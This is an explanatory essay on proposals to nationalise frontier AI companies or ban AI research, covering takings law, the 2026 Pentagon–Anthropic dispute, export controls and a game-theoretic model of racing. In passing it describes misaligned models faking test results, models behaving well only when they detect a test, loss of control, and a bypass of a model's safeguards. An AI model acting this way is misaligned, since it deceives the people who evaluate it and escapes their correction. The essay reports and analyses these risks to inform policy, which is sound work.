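# Nationalising AI Development or Banning AI Research: The Arguments and the Evidence Required

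## What do nationalising AI development and banning AI research mean?

Nationalising AI development means putting the companies that build the most advanced AI, or the parts of them that do so, under state ownership. Banning AI research means making it illegal to develop some kind of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Politicians, researchers and commentators have proposed both, and some also want governments to fund AI safety research for as long as it takes. The main proposals are limited to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which can write, program, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

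### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers collect and clean text, images and other data, then run billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding answers that people prefer, or correct answers to mathematical and programming problems that a computer can check. They then add tools, filters and an interface, and release a product.

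The scarce input to these stages is compute, or computing power. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same survey's estimate. *Trends in AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI and updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

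Even these figures understate what a developer needs, because they leave out the long period of research before the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) point to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A law that capped only the size of a single training run could therefore leave much of the research untouched.

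Few companies can pay for all this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) records testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. Because there are so few developers and the sites are so large, a government has fairly few places to look. But Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A government that took over either one would get the weights, the contracts and whichever employees chose to stay, but few of the data centres.

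Copying an AI model's abilities also costs much less than developing them in the first place. In a method called distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. They cannot advance the frontier this way, because the stronger model must already exist, but they can quickly spread its abilities to people with far less money.

### Alignment, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

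Developers train a model instead of writing out its instructions, so they cannot simply read its code to learn what it will do. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned model might fake a test result when an engineer wanted a working program. The most drastic proposals stem from a fear of loss of control, in which a system far more capable than today's pursues a goal that nobody intended and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

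Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, but the exact wording matters in a law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, applies the word to systems that substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of their bill, sets a lower bar by including any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

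Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human input. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI had not reached this point and might never do so. They also reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. If people were no longer involved, the speed of the process would depend mainly on the supply of compute. Favaro and Clark also worry that the occasional misbehaviour of current models could compound as each generation builds the next. This is why some legislators single out self-improving AI for a ban.

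### Three measures and the dangers they address

People who want drastic action fear different dangers. One is accident, with loss of control as its extreme form. Another is misuse, such as a terrorist getting help from AI with a biological weapon. A third is private power, in which a few executives and shareholders come to control a technology that everyone depends on. The last is defeat by a rival state, which for most American writers means China.

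A state takeover most directly addresses fears about private power and foreign rivals. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) focuses on private power, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". People who are mainly worried about China imagine something closer to a centralised project, a single government-directed effort that does all of a country's most advanced AI development. Such a project might also limit misuse, since fewer people would have access to the model weights. It is much less clear that it would reduce the risk of an accident, because the state would still be building dangerous AI.

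A ban on AI research is mainly meant to prevent humans from losing control of AI. Its supporters argue that if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, no owner, public or private, can be trusted with one.

Safety funding addresses the same ignorance without stopping development. It would pay for research into alignment, testing, and ways of seeing what happens inside a model. "Open-ended" means that the programme has no closing date, because Barnett and Scher think that reaching justified confidence in safety could take decades of dedicated work. Governments could adopt this measure alone or alongside either of the others. A pause without a research programme would leave alignment about as unsolved as it was when the pause began.

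### From disclosure to a permanent ban

Between leaving the companies alone and closing them down lie many intermediate steps. It helps to picture them as a ladder.

| Measure | What the government does | Who owns the company | Does advanced development go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Requires reports on training runs, test results and large computing sites | Private investors | Yes |
| Testing | Examines models before release | Private investors | Yes |
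| Licensing | Requires permission to train or release a model | Private investors | Yes, with permission |
| Equity stake | Acquires some of the shares | Private investors and the state | Yes |
| Command over production | Orders companies to serve public needs first | Private investors | Yes, on the state's priorities |
| Full ownership | Takes over the company or its AI division | The state | Yes, under state direction |
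| Pause | Forbids work above a set limit for a time | Unchanged | Not above the limit |
| Permanent ban | Forbids a kind of AI with no end date | Unchanged | Not of that kind |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay on events up to the middle of 2026, describes a similar escalation in the United States. The government first gains visibility into what companies are doing, then a say over what they may train and release, then a partnership in which it directs some of their capacity. Outright seizure comes last, after those steps have failed or in a crisis. Soft nationalisation is the usual name for this kind of growing state control without ownership.

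The order of the rungs is only rough, because a government's control over AI development does not always match its ownership. A government with a small shareholding will usually have less say over a new model than one that owns nothing but can refuse the model a licence. According to The Cairo Review, China's government has little need to seize private AI companies because it steers them through data rules, model registration, the allocation of compute and party channels. A state might also own a laboratory outright but be unable to build the next model because its best researchers have left.

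A ban can also be part of a takeover. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break their prohibition, and they compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those penalties do not stop the American government from building nuclear weapons itself. A ban on private AI development could work the same way, and a centralised project would probably need one to keep competitors out. It therefore matters whether a prohibition also binds the government's own laboratories and contractors, because one that binds only private firms creates a state monopoly.

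Unlike a permanent ban, a pause ends on a set date or when a condition is met. The best-known request for one is an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*). More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They wanted time to set up regulators, audits and safety standards, and also asked for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research".

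The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for was narrower than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the organisers did not seek to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. It suggests the total computation in a training run as a workable measure of a model's power, so that a numerical threshold could determine who had to stop. It also concedes that the reforms the organisers wanted would take longer than six months.

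### The debate since 2023

No general pause followed the letter. In May 2023 hundreds of experts, including the heads of several leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 another public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Ownership and control became prominent issues early in 2026, when Anthropic and the US Department of War quarrelled over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that by September both industry and government figures were calling for a pause on the most advanced work. That month Sanders and Casar presented their bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced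 development. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) described a plan by Representative Ro Khanna, reported days later, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

The camps cut across party lines. Barnett and Scher are among those who want an international halt. Ackerman wants public ownership. Others expect or favour an American national project, an idea that Barnett and Scher trace to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both state control and state ownership. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Cappelletti observes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to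 ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that this puts him at odds with several heads of the companies he would be overseeing. Yet Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for embracing state shareholdings after years of calling Democrats socialists.

### What a drastic measure must answer

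Governments have to choose among these measures before the evidence is conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may impose something useless or harmful, but one that waits may leave people exposed. Four questions apply to any of the stronger measures.

Views differ on how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Favaro and Clark treat loss of control as one of several possible outcomes and say they are very unsure. The kind of evidence also varies by danger. Evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks comes from solid observation, while evidence on dangers from future systems comes mostly from models, laboratory studies and theory.

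Even if the harm is real, the measure may not reduce it. Favaro and Clark point out that a company that paused alone would mainly change who was in the lead, and that developers can hide a training run far more easily than an army can hide a missile silo.

Nationalisation raises the question of compensation, and a ban would delay any benefits the banned systems might have brought to medicine or science. The industry has already committed very large sums, and Epoch AI expected its capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output.

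Barnett and Scher, both committed advocates of a halt, judge that it would carry a medium risk of locking in a bad political order, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate both that risk and the risk of war as high for an American national project. Defenders of a national project would dispute these ratings.

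## How far could a government take control of AI companies, and how far has it gone?

The US government could take control of an AI company by buying it, taking it by law and paying compensation, or leaving it in private hands and giving it orders. In 2026 the Trump administration relied on milder tools against the frontier developers: its power as a customer, export controls and a good deal of persuasion.

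### Buying, taking and commanding

Buying is the simplest way to take control if the owners want to sell and Congress supplies the money. The Trump administration had already taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM before it turned to AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

If the owners refuse to sell, the government can still take their property, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" and a "public use". Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so most disputes are about price. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the power covers land, patents, copyrights and company shares. Courts normally award fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. Boston* (1910), the Supreme Court added that compensation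 depends on the owner's loss, not the taker's gain. That rule could matter a great deal for AI laboratories, because a frightened government might value control of one far more than any investor would.

A president usually cannot order a seizure alone. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War the steelworkers' union called a strike, and President Harry Truman, who feared a shortage of weapons, ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that such an order required authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that authority. Being commander-in-chief did not entitle him to seize private property to prevent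 a labour dispute from stopping production. Congress had considered a seizure power for such disputes in 1947 and rejected it.

Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. Congress has written no statute for seizing AI laboratories, so a president who took one alone would have uncertain authority at best. Arguing that an emergency left no time might not help him, because Truman made the same argument and lost. If Congress did pass such a statute, *Youngstown* would be of little use to the owners, who could then mainly dispute how much the government paid them.

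The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives a president considerable power over companies without transferring their ownership. The government can require companies to fill its orders first, allocate scarce materials, make loans and purchases to expand production, and collect information from industry. The original Act also included a power to requisition property. Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not used it, and called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Today the Act could plausibly give the Pentagon priority over other customers for a developer's computing capacity. It is much less clear that the Act could force a developer to build a version of a model it does not want to build.

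So far, the US government has used the Defense Production Act on frontier AI mainly to gather information. President Biden's 2023 executive order invoked the Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. The order is no longer in force, as noted in the AGORA legal database's entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

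### Could the state take control at a discount?

Cost is the obvious obstacle to a takeover, but Porcaro's article suggests that a government could reduce it by taking only a majority of the shares. In his example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, while taking 51% would cost $102 million and still let the government hire and fire the directors and executives. The remaining shareholders might sue, arguing that the government had effectively taken their property too. Porcaro thinks they would have a better case if the government closed the company than if it ran the business much as before.

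In this example every share carries the same vote and the same claim on the company's value. Many technology companies separate the two. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes, and the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's entire board holds only 26% of the company. Anthropic goes further, with two shares that have no claim on its economic value. A trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it appoint a majority of the directors, and a founders' company holds the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes. Porcaro suggests that a government could control Anthropic by taking just these two shares, and might pay far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company then hoped to go public.

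Anthropic went public nine days after his article appeared. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading. The table applies his reasoning to that figure, with two simplifying assumptions: the votes outside the Class F share are spread evenly over the ordinary shares, and those shares account for the whole market value.

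| What the government takes | Approximate price | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| All the ordinary shares | $1.75 trillion | 49.9% of the votes |
| 51% of the ordinary shares | $890 billion | About 25% of the votes |
| The Class T and Class F shares | Unknown, perhaps far less | 50.1% of the votes and the power to choose the whole board |

On these assumptions, the government could pay the full market price and still lose every vote, unless Congress overrode Anthropic's share structure in the same statute. That structure protects the founders from investors, but it also concentrates control in two shares that a government could single out.

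It is unclear how much a court would award for the two shares. Porcaro accepts that the amount would probably be more than zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something. The ordinary shareholders would also say that the seizure had damaged their investment. He thinks their case might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and because it warned investors that the trust might act against their interests. But he concedes that the approach is novel, judges might be sceptical, shareholders would sue and engineers could leave. A court might also refuse to value the two shares separately if the government had plainly chosen them to avoid paying for the rest. The argument shows that market value is not a reliable estimate of what a takeover would cost, but it does not establish that a cheap takeover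 would survive in court.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two forbidden uses

The Pentagon and Anthropic had the first serious clash of 2026 over contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national-security customers but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

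Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut their ties with the company, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

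Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. It challenged the designation under a procurement statute in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, and a separate designation under a military statute in California (Anthropic, 2026). On 26 March the California judge suspended the military-statute designation, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other. MeriTalk explained at the time that Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

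The rulings in the two cases have since diverged further. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found the Pentagon's action illegal. She wrote that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed "sweeping penalties" that rested mainly on the company's criticism of the administration (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A senior Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

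On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Morse's reason was that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

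This counts somewhat against the view that state control would make AI safer, since the government was asking for fewer restrictions. It also shows the extent and limits of a customer's power. Hegseth could force Claude out of the Pentagon and its contractors' military work, with some harm to both sides, but Anthropic kept its two prohibitions.

### Early access, public shares and a two-week shutdown

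Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, took a gentler approach. It directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyberattack and defence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out its use as authority for compulsory licensing. Because the threshold depends only on cyber abilities, a model would not qualify for being unusually good at designing pathogens or unusually hard to control.

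The order was weaker than the administration had first planned. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Even so, companies may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. Later in June the White House publicly urged Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the government expected early access whether or not the law required it (The Cairo Review).

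Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). They had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell how demanding the reviews were.

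Three days after signing the order, Trump told reporters that the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said of the American public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the largest AI companies, while OpenAI's own figure was 5%. Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund would be financed by a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock and would give the public voting shares and board seats, according to Ufberg in *What AI nationalization could really look like*.

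A 5% holding would give the public some of the gains and very little control. Sanders's plan aims for both, but owning half the stock would not guarantee control. At Anthropic, on the assumptions used above, that stake would carry only about a quarter of the votes unless the law also changed the share classes. Because the plan takes the shares as a tax, it would presumably pay the owners nothing for them, and they would almost certainly ask a court to treat the tax as a seizure of property.

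Stan noted that neither Trump's plan nor Sanders's had a clear legal mechanism when they announced them. Trump had promised to meet the companies the following week. Sanders needed an act of Congress, and by September he was campaigning for his bill to ban superintelligence. The share structure that Anthropic described to investors in the autumn still left control with the trust and the founders, and Porcaro was describing a hypothetical when he wrote about government control in November.

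The government's strongest intervention began in mid-June, when it put export controls on two new Anthropic models. Fable 5 was on general release, while Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, was available only to selected organisations. Officials believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The Cairo Review says that Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them, and that Anthropic maintained the problem was limited.

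The government acted indirectly, through export controls. Supplying a controlled product to a foreign national abroad requires a federal licence, as the law firm Steptoe explains. This ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by citizenship. In practice, the ban took a leading commercial product off the American market less than a month after the president's order had disclaimed any power to license new models.

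The shutdown lasted about two weeks. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable came back with a new filter that blocked the dangerous requests but also refused harmless programming tasks more often. The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 stayed limited to American organisations that the government had approved. The government gave no public evidence for its original concern, so it is hard to say whether the shutdown prevented any harm. The episode shows that a government can halt the release of a model without owning shares in the company.

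By September the administration had returned to seeking voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

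### Is this soft nationalisation?

Writers who describe a trend towards "soft nationalisation" expect government ownership to remain a last resort. Google's AI work would be difficult to separate from the rest of its business, and taking over any leading developer would raise disputes over compensation, liability and intellectual property that could last for years. A government that can already inspect a model, delay its release and reserve capacity for the armed forces may see little more to gain from owning the company. The Cairo Review expects an arrangement like the American defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, classified work and priority for the government in a crisis.

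Critics reply that the prediction treats AI as an ordinary industry. They argue that leaders would find the money and the legal authority if they came to believe that superintelligence was close and might decide the fate of the country. That is plausible, but it leaves open how alarmed leaders would have to be before they acted.

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington further:

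- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for instance in cyberattack, biology or autonomous research, especially if its own developer thinks general release unsafe.
- Officials learn of a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer.
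- A rival shocks Washington, for example through a Chinese breakthrough or proof that China has built frontier models into its military systems.

Something like the first has already happened. Anthropic withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and the government responded with voluntary testing and a short-lived export ban. A dangerous capability alone does not seem enough to cause a takeover. The dispute over Claude has elements of the third, though the Pentagon chose to remove the model when it could not get the terms it wanted.

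Some politicians are at least keeping the option of nationalisation open. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The essay interprets this as early contingency planning. That wording alone would not authorise anyone to seize a company.

The events of 2026 only partly fit the prediction. The government gained earlier access to new models and showed that it could interrupt their release. But it weakened its own executive order, lifted the Fable restriction within weeks and left the September accord without legal force. It expanded its control by improvising responses to particular disputes, and some of that control ended with the disputes.

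### Why China has less need to seize its laboratories

China's government already had many of the powers that the US government has been improvising. It can also steer companies by supplying what they need. The Cairo Review describes pressure on the largest state-owned enterprises to invest in compute, and a Fifteenth Five-Year Plan under which the state buys computing services, supports leasing and has models evaluated. Regardless of who owns it, a private developer that relies on state-backed data centres and state customers has good reason to follow official guidance.

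A takeover could also destroy what Beijing wanted to acquire. Chinese developers depend on elite engineers, open research networks and the freedom to experiment, and plentiful state compute might not make up for losing them. Official policy reflects this worry. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and planning documents emphasise pay, recruitment and movement between companies and research institutes. These documents are better evidence of the government's intentions than of how much freedom companies have in practice.

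According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable developer resisted guidance, or if a model caused a serious security or political incident. It might also do so after a crisis over Taiwan or an American breakthrough, or if Chinese developers moved their compute to sites abroad that the state could not control. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions, and expropriate a company only if these failed.

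Each government also watches the other. Chinese analysts already cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override the state's demands. Many American analysts regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that the laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry. If both governments act on these beliefs, modest controls in one country could prompt much stronger ones in the other.

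## Would one state-run project be safer than several competing companies?

The main safety argument for a centralised project is that it would end the race between companies. If companies expect an enormous prize to go to whoever builds superintelligence first, each has a reason to skip tests that would delay it by months. A careful company may also fear that if it holds back, a careless one will win. According to this argument, merging the companies would remove that pressure. Anthropic has more or less admitted to feeling it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a version of Anthropic's safety policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

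### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. Precautions slow a team down, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer of them. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

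The ceiling μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skipping precautions rarely changes their ranking. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled, and competition drives them to take no precautions at all.

A separate number, e, measures hostility between the teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

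Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so its expected payoff rises by εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero once μ reaches en. Doubling the hostility e raises this probability by as much as doubling the number of teams n.

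The results change when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The leader then chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, the point at which the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own safety far enough to win. The table applies the formulas to a race with μ = 1, in which the weakest possible team could just catch the strongest by abandoning safety altogether.

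| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

At this value of μ, more teams and more hostility always raise the chance of disaster. When μ is high, meaning that skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 6 and hostility e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and about 0.5% with five.

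Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In 2013 they thought real researchers were close to this condition, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can test one another's released models, so the last column probably describes them better, although each company still hides its unreleased work. Secrecy is not an obvious remedy, because it can also damage the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

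### What the model leaves out

A lone team has no competitors to race, so in the model it would choose complete safety (s = 1) and the risk would fall to zero. This result depends on the assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Barnett and Scher believe that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, however slowly it is developed. If the best available precautions left a 30% chance of disaster, a monopoly could not bring the risk below 30%.

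In another respect, the model understates the case for merging because it counts only the first AI. Several projects might each build a dangerous system, and each system would be another chance for a fatal mistake. If five projects each ran an independent 10% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 41%. The real figure would probably be lower, since companies that use similar methods are likely to succeed or fail together.

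A domestic merger would also leave China in the race. Suppose four American companies merge and one Chinese project remains, so the number of teams falls from five to two. If hostility stays at 0.5, the risk falls in every column of the table. But two governments may fear each other's victory more than two companies do. If hostility rises to 1, the risk falls only from 60% to 50% when no team knows any capabilities, even its own, and hardly changes when every team knows all of them. If there were only two American companies, merging them with the same rise in hostility would increase the risk from 33% to 50% when no team knows any capabilities. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the model assumes that hostility is the same between every pair of teams and that merging doesn't make a team stronger.

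That extra strength is probably the best reason to hope a merger would help. A project that pooled American computing power might pull further ahead of China, and in the model, the further ahead the leader is, the more safety precautions it can take. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats this as a serious possibility. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all intellectual work. A large lead could let the United States slow down between AGI and superintelligence, when safety work would be most valuable.

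But the lead could disappear or go unused. China might merge its own projects, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Bureaucratic delays might offset the time saved by pooling computing power. And if a government had told voters that it needed the project to beat China, stopping would be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead. Forethought finds the net effect unclear, though it suspects that the race with China would intensify.

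Governments could try to remove the remaining rival by building AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, but the work is unfinished and Forethought does not currently plan to continue it.

### Would officials be more careful than companies?

A government might be more patient than a company because it has no investors to please. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that this would be enough. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that officials who feared defeat might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

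The US government's record on AI safety in 2026 is mixed. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on Claude, but the government also forced Fable 5 off the market over a suspected flaw in its safeguards. Neither case required officials to choose between losing a race and losing control of an AI, so both are weak evidence of how they would choose.

Companies also check one another in ways that a single project would not. Forethought points out that they examine competitors' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and have a reason to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers soon notice when a model is unreliable, but they may never notice that it behaves well only when it detects a test. Competition therefore probably improves everyday reliability more than it reduces the dangers that worry Barnett and Scher. Even so, merging the companies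 into one project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice.

Supervision from within the state could be weak too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to treat the existing companies' interests as the public interest. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, and decided that the only solution was to abolish it. The conflict of interest would be greater in a state-run AI project, because the government would be supervising itself.

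### Plans to win the race

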